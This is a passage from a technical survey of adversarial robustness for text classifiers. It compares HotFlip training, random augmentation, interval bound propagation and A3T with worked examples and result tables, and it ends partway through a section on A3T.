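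The pattern was the opposite on AG News, where the HotFlip attack understated the gains from both methods. HotFlip training raised accuracy by 10.1 points under the attack and by 16.5 points when every possible change was tested. Random augmentation raised it by 2.1 and 6.9 points. On the two SST tasks, the gains from random augmentation were small. Huang and colleagues give one figure per method with no measure of variation between training runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

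Among other failures, HotFlip missed the typo that changed "seen" to "sern" in the "million times" sentence. Running the network on all 26 single-typo variants of the sentence would have revealed it. HotFlip also missed a synonym substitution in a positive sentence about a kind of film that "hollywood too rarely provides". Replacing "provides" with "gives" made the network classify the sentence as negative.

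Zhang and colleagues prefer exhaustive accuracy because it doesn't depend on the quality of any attack, but it can take a long time to compute. When Yang and colleagues checked BERT on IMDB reviews against every combination of up to three substitutions, reviews with no damaging variant took an average of 6,448 seconds each, or about an hour and 47 minutes.

### Why HotFlip training can defeat HotFlip without removing the failures

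HotFlip training lowers the loss on the variants that HotFlip picks. This can happen because the network learns to classify every variant correctly, which is the aim, or because its gradient no longer leads HotFlip to the variants it still gets wrong. Both outcomes give a low training loss, so nothing in the procedure favours the first.

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) identified this problem in image classifiers trained against attacks that use a single gradient calculation. They compared the direction chosen by such an attack with the direction chosen by one that recomputes the gradient several times. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.13 for an ordinarily trained network and 0.02 for one trained against the single-gradient attack. The attack failed on the second network because the loss curved so sharply near the images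 that the gradient was a poor guide to the loss a full step away. A flat loss could not explain the failure, since the second network's gradients were larger on average.

A further check used images altered to fool a different network. The adversarially trained network misclassified 26.6% of images altered using its own gradient, but 36.3% of those altered using the gradient of another network that had received ordinary training. An attacker who knew the network's parameters therefore did worse by using them. For an ordinarily trained network of the same design, the figures were 69.6% and 43.8%, so using the parameters helped the attacker.

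The SST results for typos could have the same cause. HotFlip found a failure in 62% of the vulnerable sentences after ordinary training, but in only 8% after HotFlip training. Exhaustive accuracy reached only 25.8% after HotFlip training. It would have exceeded 50% if training had fully repaired the sentences on which HotFlip used to succeed and left the rest unchanged. Meanwhile, the share of sentences with a failure that HotFlip missed grew from 26.2% to 49.1%. In many sentences, training seems to have protected the model against the typo HotFlip would have chosen but not against every other typo.

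The gradient may have become less informative, or the network may have learned to resist the typos HotFlip tended to choose while the gradient stayed as accurate as before for the others. Choosing typos with an ordinarily trained network's gradient and trying them on the HotFlip-trained network could help decide between these explanations, but Huang and colleagues did not run that test. Under either explanation, a test that repeats the training attack can't reveal the remaining failures.

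### Why the gap is small for synonyms and large for typos

After HotFlip training, accuracy under HotFlip attacks was higher than accuracy under exhaustive search by 2.2 points for synonyms in SST, 3.9 for typos in AG News and 49.1 for typos in SST. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two SST tasks to the number of possible changes. An SST sentence has at most 48 single-synonym variants but up to 205 single-typo variants, and the number of combinations grows much faster for typos. HotFlip follows one estimate at a time, so it has fewer chances to choose wrongly when there are fewer combinations. It also had fewer failures to miss with synonyms, because ordinary training left only 15% of sentences vulnerable to them, compared with almost 70% for typos.

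The three gaps increase in the same order as the sizes of the largest spaces, but size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Text length probably matters too, because these networks average their filter outputs over the text. The "million times" sentence has about 30 positions for a filter five characters wide. One typo affects up to five of them, so three typos can affect about half. In a news item of 200 characters, a filter ten characters wide has 191 positions, and two typos can affect at most 20. A typo in a short sentence can therefore shift the averages much further, and the gradient is less reliable over a large shift.

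Word vectors may help HotFlip in a similar way. Synonyms often have nearby vectors, so swapping one for another is a short step. Keyboard neighbours such as "e" and "r" aren't used in similar ways, and their vectors can be far apart. Huang and colleagues also tried word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together. Accuracy rose under both HotFlip and enumeration, while clean accuracy fell slightly. This shows that shorter steps do less damage, but it doesn't show that HotFlip's estimates became more accurate.

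Even for synonyms, HotFlip became a less reliable test as the budget grew. Accuracy under HotFlip levelled off at larger budgets, while enumeration kept finding sentences that the network misclassified.

### Larger searches and different attacks

Enumeration isn't always possible, but a larger search can also expose an overestimate. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that give texts a score instead of a label. One kind, called a retriever, ranks passages by their relevance to a search query. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage and succeeds if it comes first in the ranking. The researchers trained a retriever against simple edits, such as inserted characters and swapped words, then attacked it with edits of the same kinds:

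| Training | Attack success, smaller search | Attack success, larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Against simple edits | 9.28% | 78.01% |

The smaller search ran for up to 128 steps, keeping eight passages at each step and trying eight variants of each. The larger one ran for up to 512 steps with 16 passages and 16 variants. The extra steps also allowed more edits, whereas the comparison between HotFlip and enumeration held the edit budget fixed. Some of the extra successes must therefore come from passages that can't be reached in 128 steps, so the rise from 9% to 78% reflects both a better search and an attacker allowed to make more edits.

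In their experiments, HotFlip training also made reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers, more robust to other attacks. An attack counted as successful if an edited bad answer outscored a good one. The strongest HotFlip training reduced the success rate of HotFlip attacks from 95.3% to 42.0%, and that of simple edits from 93.3% to 30.3%. It helped less against attacks that took replacement words from a language model, which make more natural-looking edits. These still succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 99.3% before, but the average number of edits rose from 48.6 to 140, counting each failed attack as 512. For retrievers, even the strongest HotFlip training left HotFlip's success rate at 100%, and only raised the average number of edits it needed from 16.2 to 21.8.

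## Interval training and the gradual rise of the worst-case loss

Many failures remained after both random augmentation and HotFlip training. Interval training uses interval bound propagation (IBP) to compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss, rather than searching for damaging variants as those methods do. It then adjusts the network to lower that bound.

### Bounds through one affine layer and one ReLU

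An affine layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and adds a constant. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each input interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. The output interval then has

centre = Wμ + b and radius = |W| r

where W holds the weights, b holds the constants, and |W| is W with its minus signs removed. A ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. Its output never falls when its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the ends of the new interval.

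Take a one-word review, "funny", which the attacker may change to "amusing". The correct label is positive. Suppose the word vectors are (1, 2) and (2, 1), and a small network computes two hidden numbers, applies a ReLU to each, and produces a score for each label (all the numbers are invented):

| Quantity | "funny" | "amusing" | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| x₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
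| h₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| h₂ = x₁ − x₂ | −1 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| z₁ = ReLU(h₁) | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| z₂ = ReLU(h₂) | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Positive score = 2z₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| Negative score = z₁ + 0.5z₂ | 1 | 1.5 | 0 to 2.5 |

Both input intervals have centre 1.5 and radius 0.5. For h₁, the centre is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 and the radius is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the interval is 0 to 2. For h₂, the centre is 0 and the radius is again 1, because the minus sign on x₂ affects only the centre.

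### From worst-case scores to a training loss

Logits are the scores the network gives each label before converting them into probabilities. Cross-entropy rises when the correct label's logit falls or another label's logit rises. Gowal and colleagues therefore build a set of worst-case logits from the lower limit for the correct label and the upper limit for every other label. The loss on these logits is at least as high as the loss on any variant of the text.

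In the example, the worst-case logits are 0 for positive and 2.5 for negative, which give the correct label a probability of 0.08 and a loss of 2.58. But the network classifies both words correctly, and its true worst-case loss is 0.47, on "amusing".

The training loss combines the ordinary loss with this bound:

(1 − w) · (loss on the original text) + w · (loss on the worst-case logits)

The weight w sets how much the bound contributes to the training loss. If the attacker isn't allowed to change anything, the worst-case logits equal the ordinary ones and the formula reduces to the ordinary loss. Every step of the calculation has a gradient, so training can lower the bound like any other loss.

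Computing the bound takes about as much computation as two forward passes, however many variants the text has. On a small network for handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for interval training, and 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with a seven-step gradient search. For text, Jia and colleagues found that an epoch of interval training took two to four times as long as an ordinary one.

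### Where the bounds become loose

The bound in the example is loose partly because it treats the two logits separately. The positive logit reaches 0 only when z₁ is 0, while the negative logit reaches 2.5 only when z₁ is 2, and z₁ can't be both. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by bounding the difference between the logits directly. Here the difference is z₁ − 0.5z₂, which can't fall below −0.5, so the bound on the loss drops from 2.58 to 0.97. In their tests, this change helped small networks slightly but had little effect on large ones.

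The rest of the slack comes from the box around the two words. The value h₁ = 0 requires the input (1, 1), which lies in the box but matches neither word. Running both words through the first layer before taking intervals would give h₁ = 1 for both. The lowest possible difference between the logits would then be 0.5, which is exact and proves that the network classifies both words correctly.

The interval method also loses information at ReLUs. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) contrasts the method's box with a tighter shape for a ReLU whose input interval crosses zero, as h₂ does. The box keeps the range of outputs but not which output goes with which input. Each later layer then combines values that could never occur together, so the bounds tend to get looser with depth. Huang and colleagues used only shallow networks and expected looser bounds in deeper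 ones.

Recurrent networks, which read a text step by step, can behave like very deep ones. Xie and Alanwar (2026) give an example in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* with a state of two numbers. Each step rotates the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15%, and adds an input that may vary by up to ε. The true state never moves further than about 4.7ε from zero. But the interval bound is a box, which has to grow to enclose a rotated copy of itself. Its radius after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), or about 22,700ε after 50 steps.

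In their trained LSTMs and GRUs (a similar kind of recurrent network), the boxes reached their maximum width after a few dozen tokens. Mamba, a newer network that also reads in sequence, doesn't have this problem. It multiplies each number in its state by a factor that is never negative and doesn't mix it with the others, so repeating this step doesn't itself make the boxes looser.

### Enclosing up to δ substitutions

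An attacker with a budget of three typos can't change every letter, but a box around all the allowed texts would include the case where every letter changes at once. Huang and colleagues designed a smaller region in three steps:

1. List every text that differs from the original x₀ by a single substitution. Call their vectors p₁ to p_M, where each one holds the vectors of all the text's symbols in order.
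2. Form the convex hull of x₀ and these M points, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all.
3. Stretch the hull away from x₀ by a factor of δ, so that each corner p moves to x₀ + δ(p − x₀).

The stretched hull contains every text with up to δ substitutions because changes at different positions add up. Suppose a text has three words, each with the one-number vector 0, and each word has one synonym with the vector 1. With δ = 2, the corners of the stretched hull are (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Changing the first two words gives (1, 1, 0), which lies halfway between (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Changing all three words exceeds the limit of two substitutions and gives (1, 1, 1), which lies outside the hull.

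Jia and colleagues let the attacker change any number of words, so they put a separate box around each word and its allowed substitutes. The two regions are loose in different places:

| Quantity computed by the first layer | True range with up to two changes | Stretched hull | Per-word boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all three words | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| First word alone | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

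The hull respects the budget but exaggerates each single change, while the boxes ignore the budget without exaggerating single changes. When the budget is unlimited, the boxes contain every allowed combination, and the only extra points they contain match no word. With the same budget, a hull would have to stretch each change in a 200-word review by a factor of 200.

Huang and colleagues run all the corners through the first layer and take the lowest and highest value of each output. After that they use ordinary intervals, which don't preserve the overall budget of three typos. Their SST network reads five characters at a time, and the interval for each group of five allows for all three typos falling in that group. So when the next layer averages over the sentence, the bound covers combinations that would take far more than three typos.

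Jia and colleagues also pass each word vector through a learned affine layer and a ReLU before forming the boxes. Training can then arrange the transformed vectors so that a box fits closely around each group of synonyms. When they put boxes around the original vectors, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on held-out IMDB reviews, compared with more than 70% with the learned layer.

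They also extended the method to operations that image classifiers had not needed. An LSTM multiplies pairs of numbers that both vary, and the smallest and largest products always occur at endpoints of the two intervals. For the intervals −1 to 2 and 3 to 4, the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result lies between −4 and 8. A similar rule covers softmax, which attention layers use to turn scores into weights that sum to 1.

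### The curriculum and its origin

Gowal and colleagues developed the curriculum for image classifiers, in which an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε. They begin with ordinary training, then raise both ε and the weight on the bound in a straight line. For handwritten digits, ordinary training lasts 2,000 steps and the rise takes another 10,000, out of 60,000 in total. The text experiments adapted this in different ways:

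| Experiment | Weight w on the bound | Size of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, images | Rises from 0 to 0.5 or 1 | Rises from zero to full size |
| Huang and colleagues, text | Rises from 0 to 0.75 | No gradual growth described |
| Jia and colleagues, text | Rises from 0 to 0.8 on IMDB | Rises from zero to full size |

Huang and colleagues gradually lower the weight on the ordinary loss from 1 to 0.25. Jia and colleagues shrink each word's box towards the original word, multiplying its size by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 over 20 to 50 epochs, depending on the task and network. If "movie" has the one-number vector 0.10 and its only substitute, "film", has 0.15, a factor of 0.2 gives an interval from 0.10 to 0.11. This interval doesn't yet contain "film", so in this phase the network trains on small shifts that match no real substitution.

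### Why early bounds are too loose to learn from

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how fast intervals widen in a network with random starting weights. In an ordinary forward pass, positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the sum of n terms grows roughly with √n. Standard starting weights are scaled to offset that growth. Interval radii don't cancel, because the formula multiplies them by the absolute values of the weights, so their sum grows with n.

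With a common choice of starting weights, each layer multiplies the average interval width by √n/4, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. The factor is 6 for 576 inputs and about 45 for 32,768. Four layers with a factor of 6 would make an interval 1,296 times as wide.

With bounds this wide, the worst-case logits strongly favor the wrong label for every text, even those the network classifies correctly. The network can lower this loss most easily by ignoring the input. If it always gives two labels equal probability, its bounds have zero width and its loss is 0.69, well below the 2.58 in the example. Shi and colleagues observe that interval training without a long warm-up can easily diverge or get stuck at a degenerate solution of this kind.

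Turning off ReLUs is a milder way to narrow the intervals. A ReLU whose whole input interval lies below zero always outputs 0, so its output interval has zero width. In one set of networks that Shi and colleagues trained on small photographs, 91% of the ReLUs ended up permanently off. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer, reduced this to 76% and increased certified accuracy.

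Starting with small input intervals keeps the bound close to the ordinary loss, so the network can learn the task first. As the input intervals grow, training can keep the intervals computed from them narrow by adjusting weights that already help the network classify. Gowal and colleagues compared the interval bounds after training on handwritten digits with those of a much slower exact solver. At ε = 0.3, the interval bounds could not rule out an error on 8.21% of the images, compared with 8.05% for the solver.

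Jia and colleagues encountered this problem in a toy task for an LSTM. The network read 3 to 10 words and had to decide whether the first and last were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. To succeed, the network had to retain the first word despite the wide intervals of the words in between.

The network got stuck in poor solutions without some epochs of purely ordinary training at the start. With 50 ordinary epochs, 50 in which the boxes and the weight grew, and 17 with both at their final values, it reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. Jia and colleagues give no figures for the runs that got stuck, so the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary training the task needs.

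### Tests that change only the schedule

The clearest evidence for text comes from Jia and colleagues, who trained three kinds of network on IMDB with each part of the curriculum switched on or off. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 held-out reviews:

| Schedule | Average of word vectors | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes and weight both grow | 68.8% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Only the boxes grow | 69.8% | 74.5% | 63.0% |
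| Only the weight grows | 46.6% | 67.6% | 43.7% |
| Both at full value from the start | 66.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

Growing the boxes helped all three networks, whether or not the weight on the worst-case loss grew too. With the weight fixed, the gain was 9.2 points for the convolutional network, 3.5 for the average of word vectors, and 1.0 for the LSTM. Growing the weight as well made the results slightly worse, by at most 20 reviews in 1,000.

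Increasing only the weight was by far the worst schedule for two of the networks. Huang and colleagues describe this schedule and report that it worked well, but they published no comparison with other schedules. Their classifiers were convolutional, and the convolutional network in the table did 2.3 points better with this schedule than with no curriculum.

The curriculum seems to matter more for deep image classifiers than for these text networks. Gowal and colleagues trained digit classifiers at ε = 0.4 without gradually raising ε, and none exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is close to guessing among ten digits. The text networks reached at least 62% with no curriculum. This may be because they had fewer layers in which the intervals could widen, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

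Shi and colleagues tested how long the rise needs to be, again only on images. They trained for 80 epochs on a collection of small photographs and raised ε over either 10 or 20 of them. For a seven-layer network with all their improvements, the share of images they could not certify was 82.45% with the 10-epoch rise and 82.36% with the 20-epoch rise. Ordinary interval training gave 82.92% and 82.84%. Lengthening the rise from 10 to 20 epochs therefore brought almost no benefit.

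Elsewhere they compared schedules of 70 and 160 epochs and found a larger gain, but the longer schedule also gave the network more training at full ε, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of the curriculum.

Their main improvements were starting weights that keep the average interval width constant from layer to layer, batch normalisation throughout, and penalties on wide intervals and unbalanced ReLUs during the rise. Together they matched or beat earlier results that had taken hundreds or thousands of epochs. The new starting weights did little by themselves. In the 160-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, another photograph collection, the uncertified share rose from 67.0% to 67.6% with the new weights, and fell to 65.6% only when they added the penalties. Wide intervals at the start are therefore probably not the only reason a gradual rise helps.

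Xie and Alanwar found that the schedule can also affect robustness to text before the document. On one task, a gentler schedule was enough for small Mamba models to keep most of their certificates when unlimited altered text preceded the document. Training Mamba directly on a bound for that situation gave worse results, with clean accuracy falling below 78% in two of three runs.

### Results on typos and synonyms

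Huang and colleagues tested interval training under the same conditions as random augmentation and HotFlip training. The last two columns are differences in percentage points, calculated from their figures:

| Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Exhaustive accuracy | Clean, compared with ordinary training | Exhaustive, compared with HotFlip training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST characters | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | −5.6 | +47.3 |
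| SST words | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% | −3.1 | +1.9 |
| AG News characters | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% | −1.9 | +5.5 |

The benefit is clear for typos in SST. Only about 20 of the 1,821 test sentences were classified correctly as written but incorrectly with some combination of typos. HotFlip also estimated the robustness of these networks accurately, since its figures match those from exhaustive search on both character tasks.

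The case for interval training is much weaker for synonyms. Its lead over HotFlip training was about 35 sentences in a single comparison, and its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower. This is possibly because the character networks could move the vectors for neighbouring keys closer together, while the word vectors stayed fixed. When Huang and colleagues switched to word vectors that already placed synonyms close together, the share of examples they could certify rose by up to 33.2%.

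Jia and colleagues, who set no limit on the number of substitutions, used an attack that keeps a population of 60 altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines them for 40 rounds. Besides IMDB, they used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the network decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker could change only the second sentence. Each cell gives accuracy under the attack, followed by certified accuracy:

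| Task and network | Ordinary training | Random augmentation | Interval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, average of word vectors | 9.6% / 0.8% | 34.6% / 3.5% | 70.5% / 68.9% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9% / 0.1% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 75.0% / 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9% / 0.0% | 33.0% / 0.0% | 64.7% / 63.0% |
| SNLI, sum of word vectors | 40.5% / 2.3% | 68.5% / 7.7% | 75.0% / 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3% / 1.4% | 70.8% / 1.4% | 73.7% / 72.4% |

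On IMDB, the best interval-trained network scored 75% under attack, compared with 35% for random augmentation and 8% for ordinary training of the same network. On SNLI, the best figures were 75%, 71% and 41% respectively. Random augmentation came much closer to interval training on SNLI, probably because the sentences are short, so a few random variants cover more of the possible changes.

For the interval-trained convolutional network, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differ by only 0.8 points, so a stronger attack could find failures in at most eight more of the 1,000 test reviews. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

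Interval training reduced the convolutional network's clean accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81%. The network scored only 86% on its training reviews, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help. Giving the worst-case bound less weight in training recovered some clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Random augmentation produced much less robustness than interval training, even with 64 altered copies of each review.

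Among reviews that the attack still turned from right to wrong, the interval-trained network had given the correct label a probability above 70% in only 14% of cases, compared with 92% for ordinary training and 87% for random augmentation. Failures that required many substitutions almost disappeared, so the attack usually succeeded after changing a couple of words or not at all.

A certificate covers only the substitutions on the attacker's list, so a network can gain certified accuracy by relying on words that have no listed substitutes. The attacker could not change words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary used by Jia and colleagues, and training would have strongly favored relying on them, so the researchers deleted them. But at least 24,389 words within the vocabulary have no allowed substitute either. Some of the certified accuracy may therefore come from relying on these words instead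 of treating synonyms alike.

### Certified training since 2025

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes intervals as central to all recent leading methods of certified training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) examines how researchers should evaluate such methods, using a search over training settings that pursues several goals at once. It assumes the attacker can change each input number within a small range, which suits pixels better than words.

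The interval rule that Gowal and colleagues published in 2018 already covered any increasing function, and Jia and colleagues certified LSTMs and attention a year later. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, says interval and related methods were long restricted to a few kinds of network and only recently extended beyond ReLUs. That overstates the restriction on intervals. Depth and clean accuracy were more serious limits in the text experiments.

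For text, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, propose an alternative that needs no list of synonyms to compute its training penalty. It penalises upper limits on how steeply each output can change with each input, and on how fast that steepness can itself change. If an input moves by δⱼ in coordinate j, output i can change by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

where M limits the slopes and T limits the curvature. They report 90.7% certified accuracy on a Yahoo dataset, about 23.4% better than a method that limits only the slopes.

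The formula doesn't explain that gain. M bounds the slopes over the whole input region, so the first sum is already a valid bound on the change, and adding the second sum can only loosen it. Any improvement must come from how the extra penalty changes the trained network. Bouri and colleagues also criticise interval training as slow and overly cautious. The loose bounds on ordinarily trained networks are consistent with the charge of overcaution, but Jia and colleagues measured modest training times.

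*CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models without intervals. It replaces random words with similar ones in many copies of a text and chooses the label that the model gives most often. This needs no access to the model's layers, so bounds can't get looser from one layer to the next. The extra computation comes during testing instead, because the model must run many times on every text.

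## How A3T divides the work between search and bounds

Interval training greatly reduced failures on keyboard typos, but Huang and colleagues and Jia and colleagues used it only against substitutions. Typists also leave letters out or type extra ones. HotFlip can search over these changes too, but it may miss the most damaging variant. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches in augmented abstract adversarial training (A3T), which searches over some kinds of change and computes interval bounds for the rest. A3T therefore needs a description of the attacker that lists each kind of change separately.

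### A language for describing the attacker

In A3T's specification language, each kind of change has a match rule, a replacement rule and a budget. The match rule picks out the parts of a text that the attacker may change. In practice it is a regular expression, a standard notation for search patterns. The replacement rule lists what the attacker may put in place of each match. Three examples from the paper show the range:

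| Change | Match rule | Replacement rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a stop word | Any stop word | Nothing | "They are at school" → "They at school" |
| Replace "nice" | The word "nice" | "enjoyable" or "pleasant" | "This is nice!" → "This is pleasant!" |
| Swap vowels | Two vowels in a row | The same vowels in reverse order | "house" → "huose" |

With a budget of one deletion, "They are at school" has three versions: the original, "They at school" and "They are school". A budget of two adds "They school".

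A specification can combine several kinds of change. If the attacker may replace "nice" once and swap one pair of vowels, "This house is nice" has 3 × 2 = 6 versions, because "nice" can stay or become "enjoyable" or "pleasant", and "house" can stay or become "huose".

The attacker can't produce "This house is plaesant", even though "pleasant" contains two vowels in a row. The match rules apply only to the original text, and all the replacements happen at once, so the attacker can't alter a word that another replacement has inserted.

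Users can add their own kinds of change to the code Zhang and colleagues released. They write one function that lists the start and end of every match, and another that lists the possible replacements for a match. On his project page, *Robustness of Deep Learning Model Inference*, Yuhao Zhang gives the example of an attacker who removes stop words from a film review and doubles its exclamation and question marks.

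### Which changes suit interval bounds

The experiments with A3T used seven kinds of change, three for words and four for characters:

| Change | Example | Keeps the length? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute a synonym | "film" → "movie" | Yes | Bounds |
| Delete a stop word | "the film" → "film" | No | Search |
| Duplicate a word | "film" → "film film" | No | Search |
| Substitute an adjacent key | "film" → "fulm" | Yes | Bounds |
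| Swap two adjacent characters | "film" → "flim" | Yes | Search |
| Delete a character | "film" → "flm" | No | Search |
| Insert an adjacent key | "film" → "fiolm" | No | Search |

A substitution changes the vector at only one position. A deletion moves every later symbol one place to the left, so it can change most of the text's vectors. Insertions and duplications move the later symbols to the right.

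These shifts are a problem for the stretched hull that Huang and colleagues designed, which A3T also uses. The hull relies on the effects of separate changes adding up, and the effects of deletions don't. Suppose the words of "The film was funny" have the one-number vectors 1, 2, 3 and 4, a blank is 0, and the attacker may delete "The" and "was":

| Text | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
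|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| "The" deleted | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| "was" deleted | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Both deleted | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Original plus the two separate effects | 2 | 3 | 5 | −4 |

The last two rows differ because the effects of the two deletions are not additive. The text with both words deleted lies outside the stretched hull, so a bound computed from the hull would not cover it. A separate interval for each position would cover all four texts, but every interval would have to widen. In a 200-word review, deleting one word near the start would widen nearly 200 intervals.

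The rule against overlapping changes helps for the same reason. If the attacker could swap two letters and then mistype one of them, the combined effect would no longer be the sum of the two separate effects.

Swaps keep the length of the text, and the effects of non-overlapping swaps add up, so the hull covers them. The released code also accepts swaps for interval training. Zhang and colleagues still chose to search over them, and report that interval training alone is limited when an attacker can combine swaps with substitutions.

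The arithmetic of a convolutional filter suggests why swaps are harder to bound. Suppose a filter multiplies two neighbouring letters, with the one-number vectors a and b, by the weights w₁ and w₂. The two kinds of change have these effects on its output:

- Replacing a with an adjacent key c changes it by w₁(c − a).
- Swapping a and b changes it by (w₁ − w₂)(b − a).

Training can make the effect of a substitution small by moving the vectors of letters on adjacent keys closer together. But almost any two letters can occur side by side in a text, so doing the same for swaps would make most letters hard to tell apart. Training could instead give neighbouring positions similar weights, which would make the filter less sensitive to the order of letters. Either way, the classifier would lose information it needs to recognise words.

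### One training step on one sentence

Suppose the attacker may delete one stop word from "The film was very funny" and substitute up to two synonyms, "movie" for "film" and "amusing" for "funny". If "the", "was" and "very" count as stop words, deletion gives four versions of the sentence, including the original. The two optional substitutions turn each of these into four, so the perturbation space contains 16 texts.

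A3T estimates the worst-case loss in four steps:

1. Split the specification into a search group, here the deletions, and a bound group, here the synonyms.
2. Search the texts that the search group can produce, and keep the k texts with the highest loss. Here k is 2.
3. Around each of these texts, build a region containing every version that the bound group can produce, and compute an interval bound on the loss over that region.
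4. Take the larger of the two bounds.

The table shows how this might turn out (the numbers are invented). The third column gives the highest loss among the four synonym versions of each text, which A3T doesn't compute:

| Text after the deletion step | Loss | Highest loss with synonyms | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was very funny | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| film was very funny | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
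| The film very funny | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| The film was funny | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.45 |

The search keeps "The film very funny" and "film was very funny", which have the highest losses before any synonym substitutions. Their bounds are 0.60 and 0.50, so A3T returns 0.60 without computing the other two bounds.

A3T reduces to a search like HotFlip's when the bound group is empty, and to Huang and colleagues' interval training when the search group is empty.

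### Why the result doesn't certify the classifier

The true worst-case loss in the example is 1.10, on a synonym version of "The film was funny". A3T's figure of 0.60 is much too low because the search discarded "The film was funny" before considering synonyms. The deletion alone raised the loss only slightly, but it made the sentence vulnerable to a substitution.

The result can also be too high. If the highest loss for "The film was funny" had been 0.40 instead of 1.10, the true worst case would have been 0.45, and A3T would still have returned 0.60. The method may give a lower bound for one training text and an upper bound for another, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and nothing in the calculation shows which it has produced.

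This is why A3T can train a robust classifier but can't certify one. A guaranteed upper bound of 0.60 on the loss over all 16 texts would prove that the classifier labels them all correctly, because with two labels any loss below 0.69 means a correct prediction. A3T's 0.60 covers only the two texts it kept and their synonym versions, eight texts in total, and the classifier gets at least one of the other eight wrong.

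A3T would return a valid upper bound if it computed an interval bound for every text in the search group. That would take four bounds in this example, but many thousands for a long text. Zhang and colleagues instead measured exhaustive accuracy after training.

### HotFlip or a full search

A3T has two versions, which differ in how they search. A3T(HotFlip) uses a beam search that keeps the k texts with the highest estimated loss. It estimates the loss with a version of HotFlip that handles any change the language can describe. A3T(search) runs the network on every text in the search group, so it ranks them by their true losses.

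If the attacker may swap up to two pairs of adjacent characters in a 200-character text, the search group alone can contain 1 + 199 + 19,503 = 19,703 texts. A full search would run the network on all of them, which is far too slow for ordinary training, but comparing it with the HotFlip version shows how much robustness is lost through HotFlip's errors.

Those errors may be especially large for the changes that A3T leaves to search, because deleting an early character can change the vector at almost every later position, moving the input far from where HotFlip computed the gradient. The order of the transformations in a specification can also affect what HotFlip finds, so the released code stores the specification as a list, although the paper defines it as an unordered set.

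A3T's result isn't a guaranteed bound if only the top two texts go on to the next step, even with a full search. In the example, the ranking used true losses and still left out the text with the worst synonym version. Keeping more texts (a larger k) is the obvious remedy, but each extra text requires another interval bound. Zhang and colleagues could also replace HotFlip with another search, such as MHA, which makes random word substitutions guided by gradients.

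### The training loss and its schedule

A3T's training loss has the same form as that of interval training, with the new estimate in place of the interval bound:

(1 − λ) · (loss on the original text) + λ · (A3T's estimate of the worst-case loss)

In the example, the original text has a loss of 0.15 and the estimate is 0.60. With λ = 0, the training loss is 0.15, and the classifier learns only from unaltered text. The training loss rises to 0.26 with λ = 0.25 and to 0.38 with λ = 0.5.

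Zhang and colleagues also took the curriculum from interval training, and raised λ linearly. The new part of A3T is how it divides the perturbation space into changes to search and changes to bound. Some of the robustness of a network trained with A3T may therefore come from the schedule, so a fair test of the division has to compare A3T with interval training that uses a similar schedule. The schedule may not be the best one, since Jia and colleagues got better results by gradually enlarging the intervals than by raising only the weight.

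### What A3T requires of the user and the network

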